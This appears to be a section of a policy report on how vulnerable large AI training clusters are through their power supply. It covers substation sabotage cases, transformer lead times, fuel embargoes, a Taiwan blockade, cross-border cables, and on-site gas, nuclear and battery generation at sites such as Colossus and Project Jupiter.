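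### Sabotage in peacetime

Small groups have damaged substations and power lines in peacetime. On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), routed power around the substation and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. The attackers have not been publicly identified.

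On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. The utility, Duke Energy, took about four days to reconnect everyone. The county had no alternative supply like the one that had protected San Jose, so the blackout was much larger even though the damage was smaller.

Recent European cases have mostly involved arson. In March 2024 a fire at a pylon cut power to Tesla's car factory outside Berlin for about a week, and Tesla estimated its losses at hundreds of millions of euros. A far-left network calling itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to an attack on a training cluster's power supply, because it stopped a single very large industrial customer.

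Two later attacks caused bigger blackouts. In May 2025 arson at a substation and damage to a pylon cut off about 160,000 homes around Cannes, in southern France, and the grid operator restored power the same day. In January 2026 a fire on a cable bridge in south-west Berlin left about 45,000 households without electricity in freezing weather, some of them for more than four days. German media reported that the letter claiming the attack, also in Vulkangruppe's name, criticised the energy use of AI data centres. The AI industry may therefore face attacks from domestic groups with limited means.

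### Easy to hit, slow to replace

Ease of attack is a poor guide to how long part of a power system will stay out of service. Overhead lines are exposed for many kilometres, but crews can put up a temporary pylon within days. A large power plant is harder to disable and can take more than a year to rebuild.

| Attack | Immediate effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | No large blackout | 27 days to repair the substation |
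| Moore County, 2022 | 45,000 customers lost power | About 4 days |
| Tesla's factory, 2024 | Production stopped | About a week without power |
| Centrenergo, 2024 | Trypillia plant destroyed | Partly rebuilt, then knocked out again after 19 months |
| AWS in the UAE, 2026 | Two of three zones down | One zone beyond restoring after six months |

Large transformers are the part of the network most likely to turn a short outage into a long one. Manufacturers build them to order for a particular voltage and site, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving one can take weeks. During the first winter of strikes, Lithuania gave Ukraine a used transformer of almost 200 tonnes, which went part of the way by sea.

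Transformer delivery times have grown since then. In June 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported that the average wait had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks, and was 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average for the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. Data centres are part of the reason, since they need the same equipment.

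A cluster that had to wait 128 weeks for a new transformer would lose enough time for about ten 90-day training runs. If the largest sites kept growing at their recent rate, they would be almost eight times as large by the time it arrived, so the outage would in effect be permanent for the interrupted run.

Utilities usually restore power sooner than new transformers could be delivered, because they keep spares, share them through pooling schemes and repair damaged units. PG&E returned its Metcalf substation to service in 27 days, a fraction of the delivery time. Whether a training cluster could recover as quickly would depend on how many transformers the attack destroyed and whether a spare of the right voltage was available within reach. Companies rarely publish how many spares they hold or where they keep them, so an outsider, including an attacker, could easily misjudge the recovery time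 by many months.

### What protection costs

After the Metcalf attack, PG&E announced about $100 million of security improvements at its substations, and American regulators approved a standard that requires owners of the most critical substations to assess threats and plan protection. Most data centres already have fences, walls and cameras, which make sense against a few people with rifles but do little against drones.

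Ukraine surrounded transformers with sandbags and stone-filled cages, and enclosed some of the most valuable ones in concrete. Ukrainian officials say these shelters have stopped drones and shrapnel, though a direct hit by a large missile can still destroy what is inside. The energy company DTEK also opened 200 MW of batteries at six sites in 2025, at a cost of about €125 million. The batteries can help steady a damaged grid but cannot replace it, since they store 400 MWh, which would run a 150 MW training cluster for less than three hours.

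The UAE has the most ambitious plans. It has been reconsidering its 5 GW AI campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. According to Reuters' sources, the government will probably spread the later phases across the country instead of using a single site of 26 square kilometres (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering building some of the campus underground and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how much this would add to the cost or the schedule, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

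Air defence costs little compared with a large cluster, but it can be expensive to use and hard to obtain. A battery of the American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, costs around $1 billion with its missiles, under 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt data centre. Each Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the long-range attack drones that Iran designs cost tens of thousands of dollars, so defenders need cheaper weapons for drones and have to save the expensive missiles for other threats. Governments control who gets such systems, and a cluster's owner has to compete with cities and air bases for them.

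Even good defences let some attacks through. Patriot air defences were stationed near the Emirati oil port of Fujairah, yet Reuters found that drones and missiles had hit the port at least 19 times since the war began. A foreign businessman who watched one of the attacks said that Iran sent swarms of drones and "one or two got through". One or two drones may be enough to start a fire at a data centre, and firefighters may then cut the power.

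Splitting a campus across several sites limits the damage from any one strike, but each new site needs its own grid connection and its own protection. A training run spread across them could still stop when one goes offline.

Spare transformers are probably the cheapest protection against a long outage caused by damage to a substation. Ten spares for a 1 GW site would cost $200 million at $20 million each, a generous estimate. That is about as much as the site's computing equipment would depreciate in ten days of standing idle. The owner would have to order the spares years in advance and store them away from the site, and they would not help if the attack destroyed the power plants or the chips.

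## Imported fuel, cross-border cables and sanctions

A state can reduce another country's electricity supply without striking anything there. It can withhold fuel for the country's power plants, power sent over an interconnector (a line or cable linking two countries or separate grids), or equipment for the country's grid. Governments usually do this through sanctions, export bans or a blockade, though an unexplained delay at a port can have the same effect.

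An interconnector can stop supplying power within a second. A fuel embargo takes effect when the importing country's stocks run out, after days for gas and months for oil. A ban on equipment may have no effect for years, until a transformer fails or the country wants to build a new power plant.

### Taiwan's eleven days of gas

Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and imports nearly all of its fuel. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts imports at over 94% of Taiwan's energy in 2024, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, gives a figure of about 98%. The most important import is liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled to a liquid for shipping.

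Taiwan generated 32% of its electricity from gas in 2016 and 42% in 2024, according to The Strategist's *Taiwan worsens its vulnerability to a Chinese energy blockade*. *封鎖啟示錄*, a feature by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN on the risk of a blockade, cites government figures of 50.6% for gas and 31.2% for coal in early 2026. Those figures include 1% nuclear power, but Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, so they probably cover all of 2025, and gas's current share may be higher.

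Taiwan keeps much less gas in reserve than other fuels. Its rules require 11 days of gas, rising to 14 by 2027, compared with about 30 days of coal and 90 days of oil, according to *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) from Vigil Consilium, a small analysis site.

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 26 wargames in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) simulated up to 20 weeks of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Without new deliveries, gas ran out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks, according to a passage The Strategist quotes from the full report. CSIS estimated that electricity production might fall to 20% of normal, at which point all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking.

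The outcome depended heavily on what the players did. In one of the worst games, described by Defense News (2025), China attacked the grid as well as shipping, and Taiwan could meet only 24% of its demand for electricity. In another game, Taiwan had strengthened its grid beforehand, the United States fought more aggressively and many merchant ships were available, and Taiwan could meet most of its demand. CSIS concluded that assembling ships and crews was the most useful preparation.

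China might not need a full blockade to cut Taiwan's electricity supply. FDD's exercise explored a slower approach, in which Chinese officials use inspections and regulations to hold up fuel deliveries. Taipei Times (2025) reports the finding that reducing LNG to a trickle would halve the grid's capacity. Taiwan's government would then have to choose whether to supply power to hospitals and other civilian services or to factories, including those of the chipmaker TSMC.

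An analyst named Chao has modelled a more hopeful case, reported in the online magazine Domino Theory. With 14 days of gas, about 40 days of coal and 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from renewables, Taiwan could generate about 90 TWh in a year of total blockade, about a third of its normal use. Chao thinks this would be just enough, because wartime rationing could cut demand by 70%. But 70 TWh was the renewables target for 2027. According to SETN's figures, renewables supplied about 15% of Taiwan's electricity, or a little over 40 TWh. With that number, Chao's calculation gives about 60 TWh, less than a quarter of normal use and close to the CSIS results.

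On 28 November 2026 about 62% of voters backed a referendum to end Taiwan's nuclear phase-out. The opposition Kuomintang had argued that chipmaking and AI needed a stable electricity supply, according to *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The vote does not authorise any plant to restart. *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the last plant to close, Maanshan, could return in two years. Its two reactors would supply only about 5% of Taiwan's electricity, but they could run for a year or more without a fuel delivery, so that 5% would matter far more in a blockade than it does now.

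### What the Gulf war did to gas shipments

At the end of February 2026, the war between the United States and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which almost 20% of the world's LNG had passed, causing a fuel shock in Asia. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) found that shipments from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates between March and June were 35 billion cubic metres lower than a year earlier. Producers elsewhere increased output by about 27 billion cubic metres, so the world's total LNG production fell by only 4%.

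The IEA's forecast assumed that the strait would fully reopen by the end of September, but it did not. Qatar had exported only 18 cargoes by the end of August, compared with 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). Trade has since partly recovered, as Bloomberg reported on 10 November in *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). However, on 5 December the head of the state company QatarEnergy announced a further extension of force majeure, the legal notice that excuses a supplier from its contracts (Kommersant, *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ*, 2026). Damaged units at Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant, will restart by mid-2029, according to Cabral's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026).

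Asian buyers paid more for gas and used less of it. The average spot price in Asia from April to June was $17.50 per million British thermal units, 45% higher than a year earlier, which drew cargoes away from Europe. In a July presentation, IEA (2026) estimated that Asian gas demand fell by 4% between March and May, as fertiliser plants cut production and power companies switched to coal. In September, QatarEnergy told customers in Bangladesh and Pakistan that they would receive no cargoes until November.

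Taiwan bought roughly a third of its LNG from Qatar before the war, but its supply held. In late July the economics ministry described domestic supply as stable and moved up its winter planning, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). The state power company estimated that fuel costs would rise by more than NT$120 billion, or about $3.8 billion, in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026) reports that the government held electricity prices steady until at least the end of December and sought public money to cover part of the cost.

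Taiwan's success during the 2026 closure of Hormuz is weak evidence of how it would fare in a blockade. The closure reduced gas supply to the whole world market, but rich buyers could still get cargoes by paying more than others. A blockade would cut off gas to Taiwan alone, and paying more would not bring a ship through unless someone was willing to escort or insure the voyage.

### Why a blockade would reach training clusters late

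Taiwan has few large AI data centres. In 2024 its state power company stopped approving new ones above 5 MW in the north of the island, because the grid there was short of power. A blockade would therefore affect frontier AI mainly through TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

A blockade of Taiwan would delay new AI clusters, but it would not stop training runs in Indiana or Texas, where the clusters already have chips that last for years. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make and then needs packaging and assembly into servers, so sites due to open in the first weeks of a blockade would probably open on time and later ones would not. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it grows by nearly 40% in 20 weeks. A blockade of that length, as in the CSIS games, would postpone about that much growth.

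The delay would outlast the blockade because chip factories restart slowly. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the Austin utility cut power to a Samsung chip plant. Power returned within days, but the plant did not reach near-normal production until the end of March. TSMC has been moving some production to Arizona, which reduces the exposure to a blockade but does not remove it.

A Chinese blockade would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, since Huawei's AI chips now come mainly from Chinese factories. It might slow the leading developers, but at the risk of a war with the United States. Other countries could not use such a blockade to restrain frontier AI in general.

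### Power that crosses a border

Russia provides the clearest case of a country cutting off an interconnector. On 14 May 2022, two days after Finland's president and prime minister came out in favour of joining NATO, the Russian-owned company RAO Nordic stopped selling Russian electricity to Finland, citing unpaid bills. The imports had met about 10% of Finnish demand. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, replaced them with Swedish power and domestic generation, and Finland joined NATO the following year. Although Finland had depended on Russia for some of its power, it was not vulnerable because it could replace the supply almost at once.

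The Baltic states depended on Russia in a way that trade figures did not show. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stopped buying Russian electricity in 2022, but their grids still ran in step with Russia's, and a control centre in Moscow kept the shared frequency steady. Russia could therefore still have destabilised their grids. On 8 February 2025 the three countries disconnected, ran on their own for about a day, and joined the continental European grid through Poland. The change took years of preparation and cost about €1.6 billion, most of it from the European Union.

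A cable can also fail without anyone admitting they cut it. The Estlink 2 cable between Finland and Estonia failed on Christmas Day 2024. Finnish police boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil, on suspicion that it had dragged its anchor across the cable. The loss reduced the capacity between the two countries from about 1,000 MW to 358 MW, but Estonia avoided blackouts. Repairs lasted until June 2025. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers, ruling that Finland lacked jurisdiction because the damage happened outside its territorial waters.

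The Estlink 2 undersea cable carries about 650 MW, which is less than the computers at New Carlisle can draw. Few undersea cables could supply a site of that size on their own. A large cluster in an importing country would draw on the whole national grid, so losing an interconnector would affect it only if the grid became so short of power that the operator had to ration large customers.

Ireland is closer to that position than most hosts. Data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. Gas produced a little over 40% of the country's electricity that year, and about four-fifths of the gas came by pipeline from Britain. About 14% of the electricity was imported over interconnectors, also mainly from Britain. Nearly half of Ireland's electricity therefore depended on Britain. Ireland had no gas storage and no LNG terminal, although in 2025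 the government approved plans for a floating terminal as an emergency reserve.

Britain has no evident reason to cut Ireland off, and a severe gas shortage or a pipeline accident is more likely than a deliberate cutoff. Most Irish data centres run ordinary cloud services, and none is among the largest AI sites. Frontier developers can avoid this exposure by building gigawatt clusters elsewhere, and so far they have.

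In Southeast Asia, the worry is that China could use its companies' roles in the grid to cut off power. Collins and Bronk note that in some months Thailand imports nearly a quarter of its electricity from Laos, where a Chinese company reportedly has a 25-year concession to run the main transmission system. China's State Grid also owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippine grid. Neither arrangement is known to have led to a politically motivated cut so far. In both cases the host government can send its own engineers into the control room, and Thailand can burn more gas at home at a higher cost.

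### Transformers, inverters and turbines

An equipment supplier can act against a customer by refusing to sell more or by interfering with what it has already sold. Interfering is faster, though nobody has shown that a Chinese manufacturer has done it to a power grid.

The main concern is inverters, which convert power from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that grids use. Most connect to the internet so that manufacturers can maintain them. The Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow shipped more than half of the world's solar inverters in 2024. Collins and Bronk cite the discovery in 2025 of undocumented cellular radios in Chinese inverters and batteries shipped to the United States, which could let a manufacturer or Chinese intelligence get around a utility's firewall. It is not known whether anyone installed the radios for that purpose, and Collins and Bronk also cite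 industrial-control experts who worry more about ordinary hacking than about hidden flaws in hardware. Lithuania has passed a law that blocks Chinese manufacturers' remote access to solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW.

The effect would again reach a training cluster through the grid. Large clusters get most of their power from gas, coal and nuclear plants, but if someone switched off several gigawatts of solar power at midday, the grid operator might have to cut power to some customers. A cluster that runs on its own solar panels and batteries would be more directly exposed.

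Refusing to sell transformers to the United States would delay new AI clusters there but leave existing ones running. The country imports about 80% of its power transformers, according to a 2025 Wood Mackenzie estimate, with Mexico and South Korea among the main suppliers. If China stopped exporting them, American buyers would compete with the rest of the world for transformers made elsewhere, and deliveries that already take more than two years would take longer.

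Three companies, GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan, make most of the world's large gas turbines, which gives the United States and its allies an advantage. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW and expected to build about 20 GW a year from the middle of 2026, so new customers faced a wait of several years. A government that wanted to slow a foreign data centre could ask the manufacturer to leave that customer at the back of the queue. China could respond by restricting exports of yttrium, which turbine blades need in their heat-resistant coatings. China produces most of the world's yttrium and has required export licences for it since April 2025.

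Sanctions on turbines have a poor record against a determined state. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned the export of energy equipment to the peninsula. Siemens sold four turbines to a Russian state company for a plant elsewhere in southern Russia, and in 2017 they were found in Crimea. Two power stations there, with a combined capacity of 940 MW, reached full output in 2019. The sanctions embarrassed Siemens and delayed the project but did not prevent it. Russia has had more trouble keeping foreign turbines running since 2022, when Western manufacturers stopped servicing them, so withholding maintenance and spare parts may work better than withholding the machines.

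### Which host countries rely on imports

Countries that host large clusters, or hope to, differ greatly in how much of their electricity depends on other countries. Where the Gulf war has changed that dependence, the table shows the pre-war situation.

| Host | What generates its electricity | Main import that others could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly domestic gas, nuclear, renewables and coal | Enriched uranium; under 1% of its power comes from Canada |
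| China | More than half coal, then hydropower, wind and solar | About a tenth of its coal |
| Norway, Canada | Mostly hydropower | Very little |
| France | Mostly nuclear | Uranium, with large stocks |
| United Arab Emirates | Mostly gas, about a quarter nuclear | Nearly a third of its gas, by pipeline from Qatar |
| Malaysia (peninsula) | Coal and gas | Almost all its coal, mostly from Indonesia, and some LNG |
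| Ireland | Gas and wind | Most of its gas and about 14% of its power |
| Japan, South Korea | Gas, coal and nuclear | Nearly all their fuel |
| Taiwan | Gas and coal | Nearly all its fuel |

The UAE's electricity supply is less secure than its reputation as an energy exporter suggests, because its power plants run partly on gas from a neighbour whose gas industry has been under attack. However, that gas arrives by pipeline and does not pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

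Malaysia's coal supply came into doubt on 31 December 2021, when Indonesia banned coal exports for a month because its own power plants were running short. Indonesia began letting loaded ships leave within two weeks, after Japan, South Korea and the Philippines protested. The ban shows that an exporter may cut off its customers to protect its own electricity supply, even when it isn't trying to put pressure on them. In a shortage, Malaysian data centres would also compete with households for power. Collins and Bronk cite estimates that data centres around Johor used 10 MW in early 2021 and 1,300 MW by November 2024, and could use 2,700 MW by 2027.

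### Could an energy embargo restrain frontier AI?

An energy embargo is unlikely to stop the largest training runs. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China together held about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, and both generate almost all of their own electricity, mostly from their own fuel. An embargo could directly affect only the countries that hold the other 10% or so, and some of these, such as Norway and Canada, need no imported fuel.

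The one notable weakness of the United States is that it buys enriched uranium from abroad. Nuclear plants supply nearly a fifth of its electricity, and in November 2024 Russia, which had been one of its largest suppliers, announced restrictions on those sales. American reactors did not shut down. Reactors rarely need refuelling and utilities buy fuel years ahead, so they had time to look for other suppliers. Canada has even less leverage. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25% surcharge on electricity it sold to Minnesota, Michigan and New York, in retaliation for American tariffs, and suspended it the next day after President Trump threatened higher tariffs on Canadian metals.

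China's power supply depends little on imported gas, because gas generates about 3% of its electricity. During the Gulf war, China's LNG imports fell by 12% between March and June, according to the IEA, but there is no sign that the shortage slowed its AI data centres. China rationed electricity to factories in September 2021 mostly because of domestic problems, namely a shortage of Chinese coal and price controls that made generating power unprofitable.

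Higher fuel prices would not restrain developers either. Asian spot gas prices rose by about $5.40 per million British thermal units in the spring of 2026. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million of these units per megawatt-hour, so the increase would add about $330 million to the cost of running a 1 GW cluster for a year on gas bought at spot prices. That is under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building such a site.

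Some writers think that dependence alone gives suppliers power over AI. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security argues that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage" and cites China's limits on rare-earth exports. Rare earths support the claim better than electricity does, because few countries can refine them and a new refinery takes years to build. Finland's experience is evidence against the claim, since the country lost a tenth of its electricity overnight and changed none of its policies.

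An embargo might work against a smaller country hosting a cluster that its neighbours object to. If Japan, Australia, Indonesia and the United States all agreed to stop selling it coal and LNG until it shut down an undeclared training run, its government would have weeks to decide and would probably give up the cluster rather than let its cities lose power. But the embargo would threaten the whole population to stop a single building, and the United States could get a similar result by withholding chips, spare parts and software from that building. The threat would also be hard to keep credible if any large exporter, such as Russia, refused to join.

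### The case for clusters in allied countries

If energy embargoes work only on countries that import fuel, a developer can protect itself by choosing host countries with a secure supply. Collins and Bronk want the United States to help create such hosts. They argue that China can add power plants and lines much faster than American utilities can, and that building abroad would make up for some of the slow growth at home. They also fear a repeat of 5G, where Huawei's equipment spread through dozens of countries before Washington offered an alternative. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers also warn that grid capacity, permits and local opposition make the American lead fragile, and that many traditional allies risk falling behind.

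Collins and Bronk's "Datacenters and Dynamos" proposal would have the export credit agencies of the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea jointly finance a data centre and the power plants to supply it. The loan terms would restrict Chinese ownership and keep any Chinese minority investor away from operating data and decisions. The new plants would also address local complaints that data centres use up scarce power. The proposal would start with Malaysia and Thailand, because Chinese companies own less of their power systems than of Indonesia's.

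The available figures suggest that the Chinese threat in Malaysia is manageable. The region has 147 plants with Chinese links, with a combined capacity of about 34 GW. Nearly half of that capacity is in Indonesia, where much of it supplies nickel smelters. Malaysia has about 4 GW, none of it in Johor, where the data centres are. If all the Malaysian plants stopped at once, the peninsula would lose capacity equal to somewhat less than a fifth of its peak demand of around 20 GW. That could cause serious shortages, but because the plants are on Malaysian soil, the government could seize them and restart them with other staff.

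The Gulf war has weakened part of the proposal since Collins and Bronk published it in December 2025. They suggest supplying American LNG to Indonesia and the Philippines, which would then rely on shipping instead of Chinese-owned plants. In the first months of the war, Asian customers with contracts for Gulf gas had to buy elsewhere or go without. American gas would not have to pass through Hormuz, but its price would rise with that of other gas, and ships bound for Manila would be vulnerable in a conflict over Taiwan.

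An ally of the United States may not have a secure electricity supply, and American policy has tended to consider whether countries are friendly rather than whether their power is secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports that would have given 18 countries and territories the easiest access and limited how much computing American companies could place elsewhere. The 18 included Norway and Canada, which have plenty of their own power, but also Japan, South Korea, Ireland and Taiwan, which import most of their fuel. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

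A host government can also change its mind about hosting a cluster. Collins and Bronk compare cloud companies to the seven Western oil companies that dominated the industry until producing countries pushed them out in the 1970s. They think cloud companies would be harder to dislodge because those companies and their allies control the supply of chips. That gives a host a reason not to seize a cluster, but the host can still switch it off. A developer that moves a cluster from Texas to Johor gives the Malaysian government the physical means to do this, and has less influence there than at home.

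## Generating power on site and spreading training across grids

A developer that fears losing its electricity can build its own supply or spread the training run over several sites. Control of a cluster's power gives leverage only if the operator cannot quickly replace that power, so the amount of leverage depends on these substitutes. Most take a year or more to install, and nearly all make the developer dependent on another party.

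### Batteries and diesel

Batteries respond within milliseconds but run down within hours. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 study of on-site power by the research firm Cleanview, reports that 176 Tesla containers will deliver 339 MW for two hours at a data centre Meta is building in Bowling Green, Ohio. Running a 150 MW cluster on batteries for a day would take more than five times as much storage. An operator can get batteries within months, and xAI had installed 324 MW of them in Memphis by May 2025, less than a year after it began work there. Replacement cells come mostly from Chinese manufacturers, but losing that supply would affect a site only slowly, unless the power swings of training wear its batteries out in months.

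Diesel generators can run for as long as fuel deliveries continue. The Uptime Institute's design standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep a day or two. A large generator burns roughly 270 litres per megawatt-hour, so a 150 MW site would need nearly a million litres a day, or about 30 road tankers. New Carlisle would need about 230 tankers a day, one every six minutes, in a region where hospitals and water pumps would also need diesel.

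Few of the largest sites have enough generators to attempt this, and new large ones take a year or more to arrive. American air rules let emergency generators run for as long as a real emergency lasts, and federal orders can require them to run when the grid is short of power. But state permits often cap the yearly hours, and a regulator might not accept a deliberate, months-long cut as an emergency, so diesel generators are much less useful in an embargo than in a blackout.

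### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Nearly all the on-site generation that developers are now building burns gas. A plant supplied by pipeline can power a cluster for years without deliveries by road. The most efficient large turbines are hard to get, and Thomas finds that some buyers must wait until the early 2030s. Developers have therefore turned to trailer-mounted turbines, fuel cells, hundreds of small piston engines and even rebuilt engines from Boeing 747s.

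GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, but a buyer has to obtain the turbine first. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site for OpenAI, ordered ten similar turbines in December 2024 and finished installing them in January 2026. A developer that lost its grid supply without warning would probably also wait about 13 months, unless it could rent turbines.

Price is a smaller obstacle. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines, totalling 1.2 GW, for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. That is less than 3% of what Epoch AI estimates a data centre of that size costs. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so turbines that let a site open a few months early pay for themselves.

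The weak point of an on-site gas plant is the pipeline that supplies it. Nearby underground storage could supply the plant if the pipeline failed, but Fortune (2025) reports that companies have built hardly any new storage in more than a decade. During the Texas storm of February 2021, gas-fired plants were the largest group of generators to fail, partly because their fuel stopped arriving. An on-site plant fed by the same pipelines would have faced the same risk.

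Trucks are a very limited substitute for a gas pipeline. Stan (2026), in *Oracle moves gas by trucks*, reports that Oracle ran a site near Salt Lake City on compressed gas delivered by road for more than a year while it waited for a pipeline. The gas cost about four times the price at a major hub. SemiAnalysis estimates that one large trailer would hold enough gas to generate 100 MW for roughly 40 minutes, so a 1 GW site would need 360 trailers a day.

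On-site generators also depend on spare parts, especially where swings in power demand during training crack turbines and break engines, as Malik's sources described. Five manufacturers, four of them American, account for 94% of the on-site equipment that Thomas could identify. Washington might therefore gain a little more influence over a cluster in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that left its host country's grid.

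### Colossus and its air permits

xAI set the pattern at Colossus. It brought mobile gas generators to Memphis from June 2024 and had its first chips running by early September, at a time when a new grid connection in Northern Virginia could take seven years. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines, three-quarters of all the on-site capacity that Thomas found operating at American data centres. The original site has since connected to the grid. According to Epoch AI, it draws grid power at off-peak times and falls back on its own generators when demand peaks. A utility that curtailed it in a shortage would not stop any training.

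The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and they have given a new party, the NAACP, a chance to stop the cluster. The civil-rights organisation sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI ran dozens of turbines without the required permits. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*).

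On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that the NAACP has the right to sue. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) also reports the second holding. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Courts in such cases often settle for fines and a deadline, so a shutdown is far from certain. Still, a private group with no control over any power line is asking a judge to shut down the power plant of one of the world's largest AI sites, against the federal government's wishes.

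### The New Mexico pipeline

Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, is a planned site in Stargate, the data-centre programme that Oracle is building for OpenAI. In April 2026, Oracle replaced the turbines and diesel generators in its plans with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells (Oracle, 2026), which make electricity from gas without burning it in an engine. All the gas would arrive through one new 17-mile pipeline, which would cost $60 million according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). The developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion in the site.

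About 0.6 miles of the pipeline's route crosses land that the state holds in trust to finance schools and other institutions. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again in July, citing greenhouse gas emissions, strain on the water supply and little benefit to those institutions (New Mexico State Land Office, *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*, 2026). The pipeline's opening then slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027 (Stan, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026).

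New Mexico had already given up some of its control through a 2025 law on microgrids, which are small private power networks. The law exempted such projects from the state's renewable-energy requirements. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) quotes critics who called a late amendment an "end run around public regulation." The developers avoided the electricity regulator, but a landowner stopped them. Other state bodies have since intervened. In August the state's Supreme Court paused a hearing on the site's air permit, according to Rep. Stansbury's office (2026), and in October the attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline inadequate, according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (Bowling, 2026).

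The federal government has taken the developers' side here too. The Bureau of Land Management approved the federal part of the Green Chile pipeline's route under emergency procedures (Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*). Energy Transfer, the pipeline company, now plans to avoid the state's land by using more federal land (Wallstreetcn's *Oracle's "Stargate" Key AI Data Center Natural Gas Pipeline Rejected Twice* (2026)).

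The refusals may not have delayed any computing. Thomas found no buildings going up at the site in April and expected the first to open in mid-2027 at the earliest, after the new pipeline date. The commissioner's power also depended on timing, because refusing land for a pipeline is much easier than closing one that already carries gas. Once gas is flowing, the pipeline company has more direct control. Energy Transfer has agreed to supply gas for three Oracle data centres, two of them in Texas, according to Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025).

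### Nuclear and geothermal plants

Reactors need refuelling so rarely that cutting off their fuel would take a very long time to stop a cluster. Getting a reactor also takes a long time. Thomas mentions that the start-up Oklo plans a 1.2 GW nuclear campus for Meta that might open around 2030, and that Fermi America wants to build four large reactors in Texas but is years away from permits. Meta has also contracted for 2.1 GW from existing nuclear plants owned by Vistra. Those plants feed the public grid, so the contract does not protect Meta from a grid failure or an order to its utility.

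A cluster powered by a nuclear reactor next door would still depend on the grid. Nuclear plants use outside power for their safety systems and normally shut down when they lose it, so strikes on Ukraine's grid could stop its reactors without hitting them. Some newer designs, including Oklo's, also need uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary reactors use, and until recently Russia was the only commercial supplier of it.

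Geothermal plants draw heat from deep rock and need no fuel, so a developer would depend only on drilling crews and on the wells staying hot. The plants are small so far. Fervo Energy planned 100 MW in 2026 and 500 MW by 2028 at Cape Station in Utah, one of the most ambitious projects. Even 500 MW is less than half of what New Carlisle needs.

### How much developers have built

Contrary Research's *Mapping the Shadow Grid* puts on-site power at 30% of planned American data-centre capacity in February 2026, or 56 GW at at least 47 sites. Contrary Research describes the 56 GW as "now under construction." By mid-2026, Thomas counted about 90 GW at 59 sites, just over 25% of planned capacity, which had also grown.

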